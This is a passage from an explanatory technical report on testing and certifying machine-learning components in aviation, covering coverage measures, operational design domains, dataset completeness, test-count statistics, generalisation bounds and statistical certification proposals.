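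This is a fair reply to the correlation studies, but it leaves a practical problem. An engineer can read a line of code that has not run and decide whether a test, a requirement or a reason for the code is missing, but cannot read a neuron that has not fired in the same way. Pei and colleagues themselves caution that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular task. The engineer can generate a picture that activates the neuron, but the picture may look like nothing a camera would record, and no requirement gives the right answer for it.

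A team has to measure coverage again after retraining a network, because retraining changes what the neurons respond to. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl make this point in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* about all measures that depend on a network's structure. They argue that testing gives more assurance when a team also uses measures that do not depend on structure, such as how well the test data cover the operating conditions.

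Neuron coverage measures may still help a team with 100,000 unlabelled pictures choose a varied 1,000 to label. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that reports these measures and applies them to TaxiNet, a network for guiding taxiing aircraft. But the evidence does not justify a certification rule that sets a minimum score.

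### The code around the model

A learned component also contains a lot of hand-written software. In the sign reader, this software resizes the pictures, discards old ones, notices when the camera has failed and suppresses readings above 30 knots. It contains ordinary branches, and an untested one can be as dangerous as a bad weight. Statement coverage will show if no test has simulated a camera failure. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the aviation committee's draft leaves DO-178C unchanged for the software that implements a model, so the coverage rules for each level still apply.

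Coverage can reveal code that never runs, even in the part of the program that does the network's arithmetic. Programmers often speed up such code by processing a fixed number of values at a time, such as eight, with a separate block for any left over. If every layer of the frozen network has a multiple of eight neurons, the separate block never runs, and the team has to justify keeping it or remove it. General-purpose machine-learning libraries may contain much more code that a particular network never uses.

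Engineers also have to decide whether to measure coverage in the source code or in the compiled machine code. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests which run every statement of logic-heavy source code might run 75% or less of the resulting machine code. A compiler that rearranges a network's loops for speed can add branches that are not in the source, and tests with full source coverage may never run them.

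## How can developers show that test data cover the operating conditions?

Developers can divide a component's operating conditions into measurable ranges and check which ranges and combinations of ranges their test data contain. This check shows how well the data cover the conditions the developers listed, but it can't show whether they missed any.

### Turning conditions into parameters

An operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which a component should work. "Daylight and clear weather" is too vague to check data against, so engineers break an ODD down into parameters and give each one a range or a set of values. If the company wants its sign reader to work all year round, the ODD might start like this:

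| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, rain, snow, fog |
| Light | Dawn, midday, dusk, night |
| Distance to sign | 10–11.5 m, 11.5–13 m, 13–14.5 m, 14.5–16 m |
| Sideways offset | 0–2 m, 2–4 m, 4–6 m, 6–8 m |
| Ground speed | 0–7.5, 7.5–15, 15–22.5, 22.5–30 knots |
| Sign surface | Clean, wet, faded, partly covered |
| Camera lens | Clean, wet, dirty, scratched |
| Background | Grass, tarmac, snow, buildings |

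Distance, offset and speed are continuous, so the engineers cut them into bands, or bins, that they can count.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, worked through this process for a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. They first listed the conditions for the whole system, marked each as included or excluded, and then worked out what each neural network needed. The network that advises pilots to climb or descend needs the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, not the altitude of either. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network looks at most 60 seconds ahead. The largest difference that matters is therefore

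(5,000 + 5,000) ft/min × 1 min = 10,000 ft

The finished ODD for this network has 16 entries. One sets the pilot's reaction time to zero, and two others assume that satellite positions contain no error. A team could therefore cover the whole ODD without testing delayed pilot reactions. Werner and colleagues also assume that any condition missing from the system's list has no effect on the system, which developers must later validate.

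They criticise a six-parameter ODD that MLEAP, a research project for EASA, drew up for a similar system. It doesn't specify the type of aircraft, for example, so helicopters could end up in data meant for aeroplanes. MLEAP's network had to reproduce a table of precalculated advice. The six parameters are nearly all the inputs to that table, so they are enough to verify that the network matches it, but not to validate the advice for an aircraft that turns more slowly than the table assumes.

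### Completeness and representativeness

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project, quotes the agency's definitions of two properties a dataset should have. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD. It is representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs the component will receive in use.

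One test set may not serve both purposes. Suppose that 1 sign in 1,000 has snow on it, and that the model misses 40% of those signs and 1% of the others. A representative set of 5,000 signs would contain about five snowy ones, too few to reveal the problem reliably. A set with 2,500 of each would reveal it clearly, but the model would miss 20.5% of that set. In service it would miss

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 40% ≈ 1.04%

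If the team knows how common snowy signs are, it can calculate this figure from the balanced set by weighting the two results. Otherwise, it needs a second set, collected in ordinary operation.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose a way to measure representativeness one parameter at a time. The team chooses a target distribution *P*, preferably from real-world data, and compares it with the distribution *Q* of the test data:

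*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) · ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. If 90% of real signs are in clear air and 10% in fog, but the test set has half of each, then

*D* = 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

Stefani and colleagues would rate this result "poor", although the extra fog makes it a better test of the reader in fog.

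They tried the method on 1.97 million rows of data from simulated near-collisions. Coverage was high, with altitude differences in 89.65% of the bins. But the divergence was 1.04, well above their failure threshold of 0.5, because most of the values lay within 500 feet of zero and the target distribution was much wider. Data can therefore cover almost all of a range and still be distributed very unrealistically. These data may still be suitable for testing, since a collision warning matters most when altitude differences are small. The researchers also assumed the target distribution for the demonstration and took the data from earlier experiments with a different purpose.

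The standard chi-squared test was no help with so many rows. It rejected even a parameter whose distribution matched its target almost perfectly, because a large enough sample makes any tiny difference statistically significant. The researchers therefore added a measure called Cramér's *V*, which corrects for sample size:

*V* = √( Σ (*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*))² / *P*(*x*) )

The reported *V* of 0.17 for the altitudes, rated "good", is probably a miscalculation. If 90% of the data lie in a band whose target share is 40%, the formula gives at least √(0.5²/0.4 + 0.5²/0.6) ≈ 1.02, which is above the failure threshold of 0.40. A team that adopts these measures should check them on a small example first.

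Rows from the same simulated flight also resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent rows would. Stefani and colleagues assume that the samples are independent but don't test this assumption.

### Counting combinations

A component can handle two conditions separately and fail when they occur together. In the earlier example, the training set had wet signs at noon and dry signs at dusk but no wet signs at dusk. Checking each parameter by itself would not have revealed the gap.

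The eight parameters in the sign reader's ODD have four values each, so there are 4<sup>8</sup> = 65,536 combinations. If a team took ten minutes to set up and photograph each one, it would need about 15 months of work around the clock. It could instead aim to include every pair of values, such as "wet sign" with "dusk", in at least one test. Eight parameters form 28 pairs of parameters, and each of these has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values:

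| Coverage | Combinations to cover | Covered by one test | Lower limit on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 × 16 = 448 | 28 | 448 / 28 = 16 |
| All triples | 56 × 64 = 3,584 | 56 | 3,584 / 56 = 64 |
| All eight values together | 65,536 | 1 | 65,536 |

The team can't quite reach the first two limits. To cover all the pairs in 16 tests, no pair could repeat, which is possible with up to five four-valued parameters but not with eight. Programs that search for small test sets usually produce sets of 20 to 30 tests for a problem this size. The minimum for triples is also somewhat above 64.

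Covering all pairs takes few tests and would have revealed that the test data lacked wet signs at dusk. Stefani and colleagues note that EASA's guidance anticipates this kind of coverage. But 24 tests can contain at most 24 × 56 = 1,344 of the 3,584 triples, or 37.5%. If the reader fails only on faded signs at night through a dirty lens, a set of 24 tests that covers every pair will probably miss the problem. Covering all triples would include that combination, but perhaps in only one picture, which is too few to show that the reader handles it. Neither kind of coverage shows how often the conditions occur in service.

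In a companion paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) set a stricter goal of at least one test in every combination of bins that could matter. They divided altitude difference into 100 bins, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time until the aircraft are closest into 60, which makes 192,000 combinations. They used physics to remove combinations that cannot lead to a collision. For example, two aircraft 1,500 feet apart in altitude with five seconds left would have to close that gap at 18,000 feet per minute to collide, but the ODD allows at most 6,400. The method cut the space to verify by roughly 60% and produced a list of untested combinations that engineers could turn into new tests.

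This approach works because the system has only a few numerical inputs with known physical relationships. No comparable equation rules out combinations of fog, faded paint and lens dirt, and the method doesn't handle categories that engineers can't put on a numerical scale. Stefani and colleagues also caution that a test in a bin may not reveal a fault there. A test exposes a fault only if the faulty part runs and produces a wrong intermediate result, and the error reaches the output.

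### What MLEAP found

Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran MLEAP from May 2022 to May 2024. Slides that EASA (2024) hosted at the project's closing event report that the team found more than 80 methods for assessing completeness and representativeness and selected about 20 for testing. The researchers tried them first on simple public datasets and then applied the suitable ones to three aviation projects:

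| Project | Goal | State of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | At most 10% of words wrong, whatever the accent or noise | Few women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents, and many speakers whose role is unknown |
| Finding damage in photographs of aircraft | 95% accuracy | 5,225 pictures for dents but only 37 for lightning strikes, 3 of them in the test set |
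| Avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft | Reproduce a table of advice | Every input in the table is available |

A program found the shortage of Chinese-accented women in the speech data by searching recorded attributes, such as gender and accent, for combinations with too few examples. This search was useful because the system had to work with Chinese accents, and a team that checked gender and accent separately could have missed the shortage. But the program needs good records about each example, so it was of little use for the aircraft photographs, which had few such records.

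No method measured completeness or representativeness directly, and none worked for every kind of data. In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues explain that an objective measurement would require knowing the exact extent and distribution of the real phenomena. They also describe a trade-off between the two properties, because developers have to over-represent rare cases for a model to learn them. They advise developers to start with the ODD when specifying and collecting data, then use the trained model's behaviour to find what the data lack. This is sensible, but assessors must still judge the argument for each dataset without a pass mark.

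### Looking for gaps inside the model

A network turns each picture into a long list of internal numbers before it gives an answer. Engineers can treat that list as a point in a "feature space", where pictures that produce similar lists lie close together. If the test pictures leave part of the space empty, engineers can collect more pictures that fall there. This approach is attractive because a gap might correspond to a condition that nobody put in the ODD.

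MLEAP tested four such measures. One checks whether the classes in a dataset are the same size, another measures how examples are distributed around the centre of their class, and the other two measure how many examples lie near the boundaries between classes, where classification is difficult. On MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, the boundary measures identified pairs of digits that the network tended to confuse, such as 2 and 6. On the aircraft photographs, EASA's report calls the results inconclusive. The measures compare classes, but there was only one class of lightning damage, and the network's top two predictions for dents were too similar to define a boundary.

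In the speech project, researchers tried four ways of converting recordings into points. None placed recordings with similar meanings close together, so the researchers could not use the distances between points to identify missing phrases.

Feature-space measures can also miss gaps in the test data. If a network has never learned to respond to snow, it may place snowy and clean signs at almost the same point, and the measure will show no gap even if the test data include no snowy signs. As with neuron coverage, the team must measure again after retraining.

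### Filling gaps with simulated and generated data

When a condition is rare or dangerous, developers can alter existing pictures or make new ones. MLEAP's aircraft-inspection dataset contained 20 altered copies of each lightning-strike example and 5 of each dent. The team plotted the pictures on two axes that captured as much of their variation as possible. After the additions, the lightning pictures filled their part of the plot more evenly, which the researchers took as a sign of better completeness. The dent pictures moved away from their original pattern, which may mean they had become less representative.

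The first conclusion is too generous. Twenty altered copies of a photograph can teach a model to tolerate changes in angle or brightness, but they all show the same lightning strike. The team's own measurements support this doubt. The typical amount of information in a picture hardly changed after the additions, which the team concluded had spread the existing information around without making the pictures more complex.

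A simulator can create new situations, but developers have to show that its results hold in reality. The difficulty depends on the inputs. A collision-avoidance network receives a few numbers, which a simulator can calculate accurately from the laws of motion. But in the experiments behind Stefani and colleagues' data, software carried out the network's advice automatically, so the results don't cover pilots who react late or ignore it.

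Camera images are much harder to simulate faithfully. Dmitriev and colleagues' sign reader and Bennaceur and colleagues' repaired braking system both did well on simulated images, but neither result shows how the models would do on real ones.

A team can test how well simulated results predict real ones by recreating real scenes in the simulator and comparing the model's answers picture by picture. Suppose the sign reader misses 10 of 200 real signs and 10 of their 200 simulated copies. If only one sign is missed in both versions, the simulator is a poor guide to which signs the model will miss, even though the totals match. Agreement in daylight also doesn't establish agreement in fog, so the team needs real pictures from across the ODD to justify using simulated ones there. Without that comparison, a pass in simulation is weak evidence that the model will work on a real taxiway, though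 engineers can still use simulated failures to decide what to check there.

### Wrong labels and leaks between datasets

A test set can cover every condition and still give a misleading score if its labels are wrong. The MLEAP team ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for suspicious data, on the 60,000 MNIST pictures. According to the slides from EASA's event, Cleanlab found 120 label errors and 722 near-duplicates. If all 120 labels are wrong, a perfect model would score only 99.8%. That may not matter for a component that is allowed to misclassify one picture in ten, but nobody could use these labels to verify an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

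Cleanlab finds possible label errors by comparing labels with a model's confident predictions. The model must not have trained on those labels, because it may have learned their mistakes. The MLEAP team couldn't meet this condition for the aircraft photographs because it had no time to retrain the model on different divisions of the data. Cleanlab flagged three labels in that set, and people who checked them found all three correct. A team should therefore use such tools to choose which labels to inspect, not to correct them automatically.

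Near-duplicates cause a different problem. If a test picture is almost identical to a training picture, the model can get it right by remembering the answer. Suppose a camera takes 12 pictures on each approach to an airport sign, and the team puts a random 80% of all pictures in the training set and the rest in the test set. The chance that all 12 pictures of an approach land in the training set is 0.8<sup>12</sup> ≈ 7%, so about 93% of approaches will have pictures in both sets. The test would then measure how well the model recognises approaches it has already seen. To avoid this, the team should assign whole approaches, or better, whole airports, to one set or the other.

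### Conditions that nobody listed

The main objection to these counts is that they cover only conditions that somebody thought of. If the team left "sign surface" out of the sign reader's ODD, a test set could contain every combination of the other seven parameters and still have no snow-covered signs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can enumerate every driving situation, but points out that conventional testing faces the same difficulty. The difficulty is worse for learned models, though. A programmer can see that the speed rule's inputs don't include snow on a sign, but any pixel in a picture can affect an image model's answer.

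One reply is to monitor the component in service and reject unfamiliar inputs. Werner and colleagues point out that a monitor that checks only whether conditions are within the ODD can't check parameters the ODD leaves out. Such a monitor therefore doesn't answer the objection. A monitor that compares each new image with the training data might detect snow even if the ODD has no parameter for it. But if it works in the network's feature space, it has the blind spot described above.

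Data from service can reveal missing conditions more directly. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures that de Gelder and colleagues proposed for automated vehicles. The first is how much of the ODD the recorded driving scenarios cover. The second is how much of the recorded driving fits the categories in the developers' catalogue. Any driving that fits none of them points to a missing category. The company could run the sign reader on ordinary flights without showing its readings to the crew, and have people examine the approaches that fit no category.

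Such records also give a rough estimate of what remains unseen. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 approaches into kinds and find 12 kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical formula, puts the chance that the next approach will be of a new kind at about

12 / 10,000 = 0.12%

The estimate holds only if future flights resemble the recorded ones, so data from one summer provide little evidence about flights in snow. It also depends on engineers recognising new kinds of operating conditions.

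The company can also narrow the ODD. For a collection of plant photographs that covered some species poorly, MLEAP suggests limiting the system to species with enough pictures. The sign reader could begin at three airports, in daylight, on dry taxiways, where people can inspect every sign in advance. Surprises are less likely there, and the team can test more of the remaining combinations.

Someone still has to keep the component within those limits. Ground speed and location are easy to check automatically, but detecting that snow hides part of a sign is almost as hard as reading the sign. The company would do better to switch the reader off whenever the airport reports snow, although pilots would lose its help on many snowy days when the signs are clear.

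## How many tests does a failure-rate claim need?

To show with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in *N* uses, a team needs about 3*N* tests without a failure. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes 299 tests. Showing that a component meets aviation's strictest target, one failure in a billion hours, takes three billion hours of testing. The tests must also resemble real use, be independent of one another, and all use the same version of the model.

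### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component fails on each use with probability *p*. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence, the team chooses *n* so that a component exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

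The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. When *p* is 0.01, the exact formula gives 298.07, so the team needs 299 tests. If a system runs continuously and fails at a rate *λ* per hour, the chance of no failure in *t* hours is e<sup>−*λt*</sup>, so the same reasoning gives *t* ≥ 3/*λ*.

| Claim | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|
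| Fewer than 1 failure in 10 uses | 29 tests |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 uses | 299 tests |
| Fewer than 2 in 10,000 uses | 14,978 tests |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| Fewer than 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |

The 95% confidence level means a component that is too unreliable would pass at most 5% of the time. Confidence levels are often misread as the probability that the particular component tested meets the limit. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, warns against this mistake.

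Even a component that fails 1 time in 200, half the limit of 1 in 100, has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 tests. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail no more than about 1 time in 2,800. A team can allow for a failure or two by planning a longer test. A result of at most one failure in 473 tests, or at most two in 628, supports the same claim, but the team has to choose the plan before it sees the results.

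### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or 1.1 million years, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

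Extrapolating from past repairs doesn't shorten testing enough to make it practical. In reliability growth modelling, engineers plot how a program's failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extend the curve. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to 0.08% over six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended that curve and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the one-in-a-billion target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing, even if the curve held that far.

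Redundancy can lower the failure rate, but a claim that relies on independent failures needs evidence of that independence. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Learned models have an obvious reason to fail together, since three networks trained on the same pictures may all miss the same snow-covered sign. Joint failures are also hard to measure by testing the whole voting system. If they occur once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see one.

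Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit by a different route. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who starts out with no opinion about it. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the observer should put the chance of another *t* hours without one at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 0.1% chance of running another million. An observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting a 50% chance of a billion more.

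The number of decisions a system makes is more of an obstacle than the number of hours it runs. A flight-control program may process ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the same target in 1.3 years. Computers have also become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini, looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), accept that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing. But they point out that doubts then shift to whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are right. They also say they never set a universal limit, although they are often credited with one of 10<sup>−4</sup> or 10<sup>−5</sup> failures per use. What a team can show depends on the system and on how much testing the team can pay for.

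Moderate targets are therefore realistic for some systems. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulate 300,000 hours in about five weeks, but would need a thousand years to reach three billion. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, where a team that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He doubts that quantification will be practical in every case. Similarly, according to Daniels and Tudor, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top integrity level but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

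### What counts as a test

In the formula, *p* is the failure probability for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If the team photographs 299 signs on clear days, the results apply only to clear days. Even for conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini note that the same product can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another. If the test set contains extra snow and fog, the team must reweight the results, as the previous section explained.

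The need for independent tests is easy to overlook with video. In ten seconds, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second can take about 300 of the same sign in the same light. If snow covers the sign, the model will probably miss it in every frame. Cima and colleagues distinguish this from an isolated error, where changing a single pixel might correct the answer and the next frame is no more likely than usual to fail. Errors persist across frames when conditions are intrinsically hard or the training data covered them thinly. These persistent errors matter most here because a system that combines several frames can outvote only isolated ones.

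A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much correlation costs. If a test set has *n* pictures, with *m* from each approach to a sign, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for two pictures from the same approach, the set provides about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent pictures. With 3,000 pictures, 12 per approach and a correlation of 0.8, that is 3,000 / 9.8 ≈ 306. A cautious team would count each approach as one test, which gives 250. Even that can be generous if the aircraft passes the same few signs every day.

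The model must also stay frozen. If the team retrains the reader after it fails its 280th test, the count starts again at zero. Littlewood and Strigini are just as strict about repairs to ordinary software, because a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. They see only one way to gain confidence that it hasn't, which is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

### Testing one model after another

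Starting the count again isn't enough if the team keeps trying until a model passes. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time, and the team wants to show a failure probability below 2%. The zero-failure rule calls for 149 tests, and the model passes them all with probability

0.98<sup>149</sup> ≈ 4.9%

The team tries 20 such models. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.049)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

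The team then installs the model that passed and reports 95% confidence, although the chance that at least one candidate would pass was over 50% even if all of them were unacceptable.

If the team reuses its test set, the chance could be well below 64%, because retrained versions of one model tend to fail on the same pictures. But it could also be far higher if the team trains each version to correct the failures it saw in the last one. That team will eventually have a model that passes those 149 pictures, however it performs on others. Cima and colleagues allow a team to evaluate several models on one test set only under careful control, because otherwise the guarantees about new data may no longer hold.

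New pictures alone don't solve the problem. With a fresh set of 149 for each of the 20 models, the tests really are independent, and the chance that a bad model gets through is the full 64%. The team also has to make each test stricter. If it allows for 20 attempts, each bad model should have at most a 5% / 20 = 0.25% chance of passing, which requires

ln(0.0025) / ln(0.98) ≈ 297 tests

| Procedure | Test pictures needed |
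|---|---|
| Choose one model using other data, then test it once | 149 |
| Test up to 20 models on one sealed set, and tell the team only "pass" or "fail" | 297 |
| Test up to 20 models and show the team every failure, with a new set each time | Up to 20 × 297 = 5,940 |

The sealed set can be used for all 20 attempts because the developers learn almost nothing about its pictures from a bare "fail", so they cannot fit the next model to them. But they also can't learn what went wrong. To repair a model they need to see the pictures it failed on, and once they have seen them, those pictures belong with the development data. The sensible compromise is to repair models using a separate development set and save the sealed one for models the team expects to pass. Somebody other than the developers should hold the sealed set and record every attempt, including the failed ones.

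### From a system target to a model target

Aviation sets no failure rates for ordinary software, but Pai expects authorities to require them for learned components. Even a frozen network has a failure probability, he explains, because pictures arrive with different frequencies. That probability is the total frequency of the pictures the network gets wrong.

His No Entry sign detector shows how a target passes from the aircraft to the network. The safety assessment rates a missing alert as minor and allots missed signs a budget of 4 in 10,000 flights. An average flight passes two such signs, so the budget for each is 2 in 10,000. The 6-out-of-12 calculation described earlier then turns that budget into a limit on misses per picture:

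| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Component | Misses a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations |
| Network, on all pictures it could meet in use | Misses at most 12.4% |
| Network, on the test set | Misses at most 10% |

The gap between 12.4% and 10% leaves room for the network to do somewhat worse in service than in the test.

A 10% limit is much easier to test than 2 in 10,000, but the conversion assumes that the 12 pictures are independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. He defends the calculation by arguing that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so any network verified to meet the requirements will also meet the safety target. The average miss rate alone can't support that conclusion, as the earlier example of snow-covered signs showed.

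Pai says that the team must verify the component against all its requirements using realistic, correlated pictures. One of these requirements is the 2-in-10,000 limit on whole signs, which takes 14,978 approaches without a miss to verify under the zero-failure rule. An airline that recorded 100 approaches a day, without showing the crew any alerts, could finish in five months. A plan that tolerated one miss would take about 23,700 approaches. This much testing is burdensome but possible for a failure that the assessment rates as minor. The target for a catastrophic failure is far stricter, and no airline could collect enough approaches to verify it.

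The method doesn't yet cover false alarms. Pai analyses only scenes that contain a sign, and he says this makes the requirements too optimistic.

### Why generalisation bounds are often too loose

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data used to measure it, provided both come from the same distribution. Pai uses one called Hoeffding's inequality. To keep the chance of an error larger than *ε* in the measured rate below *δ*, a team needs

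*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

independent pictures. He sets *ε* to 0.012, half the gap between 12.4% and 10%, and *δ* to 0.001, which gives 26,393 pictures. The bound holds for any distribution of errors, so Pai calls it pessimistic and suggests that a normal approximation would need fewer. For a miss rate near 10%, the approximation gives about 6,800.

Those numbers don't depend on the size of the network, because the team fixed the network before it drew the test pictures. A bound based on the training pictures is another matter. Training picks the weights that suit those pictures, so the bound has to hold at once for every model that training could have picked. If there are *H* possible models, the simplest version is

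*ε* = √( (ln *H* + ln(2/*δ*)) / (2*n*) )

A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2<sup>32,000,000</sup> possible settings, so ln *H* is about 22 million. With 100,000 training pictures, *ε* is about 10.5. This limits the error rate on new pictures to at most 1,050 percentage points above the training error, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing *ε* to 0.012 would require 77 billion pictures.

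The bound is so loose because it allows for every possible setting of the weights, including those that memorise the training pictures and fail on everything else. Training usually finds much better settings. Tighter bounds take account of this, but for a finished model a test on fresh pictures is simpler. Pai's formula, as written, is sound only for test data because it has no term for the number of possible models, though he suggests that it can also give the size of the training set.

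The theory gives more practical answers when the set of possibilities is small. In *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, Blohm (2025) applies it to specifications learned from a system's observed behaviour rather than to the network inside the system, and reports that the number of samples needed remains manageable even for complex classes of specification.

Even a tight bound on the failure rate describes only an average over the operating conditions, so Cima and colleagues also call for checks on subsets of those conditions. Each subset needs its own sample. Showing a failure probability below 1 in 100 for each of the 48 combinations of weather, time of day and airport in an earlier example would take 48 × 299 = 14,352 tests.

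### Credit for earlier evidence

A team usually has some evidence before it starts testing, such as results from an earlier version or a development process that has worked before. Bayesian statistics lets it include this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution that describes what it believed before the new tests. Suppose the team wants to be 95% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 100. With a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, it needs 298 tests without a failure. If it gives full credit to 199 relevant passes from an earlier version, it needs only 99 more. The team has to judge how much credit, if any, tests of the old model deserve after retraining.

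When the target failure rate is extremely low, confidence that a system meets it depends almost entirely on what the observer believed before testing. In one form of Littlewood and Strigini's model, an observer who gives even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for 1,000 hours must have given even odds of 999,000 before the test. Littlewood and Strigini are also sceptical that a good development process can justify such confidence. If all *n* past projects met their targets, an observer with no earlier opinion should put the chance that the next one will too at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore still leave about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target.

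Rushby describes a more useful way to combine testing with other assurance work, based on the probability that software is perfect. Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect and ask for enough random testing to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which takes about 3,000 tests. If they accepted that ordinary assurance work leaves at most a 1 in 10 chance of imperfection, they could reach the same overall figure by showing a failure rate below 1 in 100, which takes about 300 tests. This seems reasonable for a small program that reviewers can read. It gives almost no help with an image model, because everybody expects such a model to make some mistakes, and nobody would assign a useful probability of perfection to one that is allowed to miss one picture in ten.

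### A proposal for statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems by statistical testing. An authority would publish the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise. The developer would then test the system with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which don't need access to the weights. After any material update, the developer would test again against the same limits.

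RoMA starts with a picture that the network classifies correctly. It makes many randomly disturbed copies and, for each copy, records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they don't, and uses the fitted curve to estimate how often a disturbance would cause an error. gRoMA averages the estimates over many pictures and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

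On networks of 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method. That is good evidence for claims such as "fewer than 5 in 100". But Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an automatic braking system and a limit of 10<sup>−9</sup> failures per hour, and they report no measured failure rate for it. They say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size for this limit at 99% confidence, but don't give the answer. Even if the limit applied to each picture and not to each hour, the margin could be no larger than 10<sup>−9</sup>, so the developer would need

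ln(100) / (2 × (10<sup>−9</sup>)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> pictures

At 1,000 pictures a second, that would take about 73 million years. The zero-failure rule needs only 4.6 billion tests for the same claim.

Fitting a curve doesn't make the smaller samples adequate. A probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, and a sample of 1,000 disturbed pictures will rarely contain anything beyond about three. The estimate therefore depends on the curve keeping its shape where there is no data. Even if the shape is right, a true spread 10% wider than estimated makes the failure probability about 25 times higher. Levy and Perl themselves warn that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic region of failures, which can lead to an unsafe system being certified.

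The procedure also leaves out pictures that the network gets wrong before anyone disturbs them. A detector that misses 5% of pedestrians in undisturbed pictures could still score well on the other 95%, so a regulator would need a separate limit on such errors.

The first half of the proposal is more valuable than the second. If an authority published its limits in advance, developers would have to state what failure rate they are claiming and for which conditions. For moderate rates, they could support the claim with the zero-failure rule, which does not assume a particular shape for a curve.

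## When can proofs or run-time monitors reduce the testing needed?

A proof can replace some tests if engineers can write down a property that the network's outputs must satisfy, and if the network and the range of inputs are small enough for verification tools to handle. A run-time monitor can lower the reliability required of the learned component, so fewer tests are needed to demonstrate it. But the monitor and the fallback it triggers then need thorough verification too.

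### How a verifier checks infinitely many inputs

A test checks one input. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within a limit for every input in a region. Suppose a tiny network steers a taxiing aircraft back towards the centre line. Its input *x* is the aircraft's sideways offset, from −2 to 2 metres, and its output *y* is the size of the steering correction in degrees. It has two neurons, *a* and *b*:

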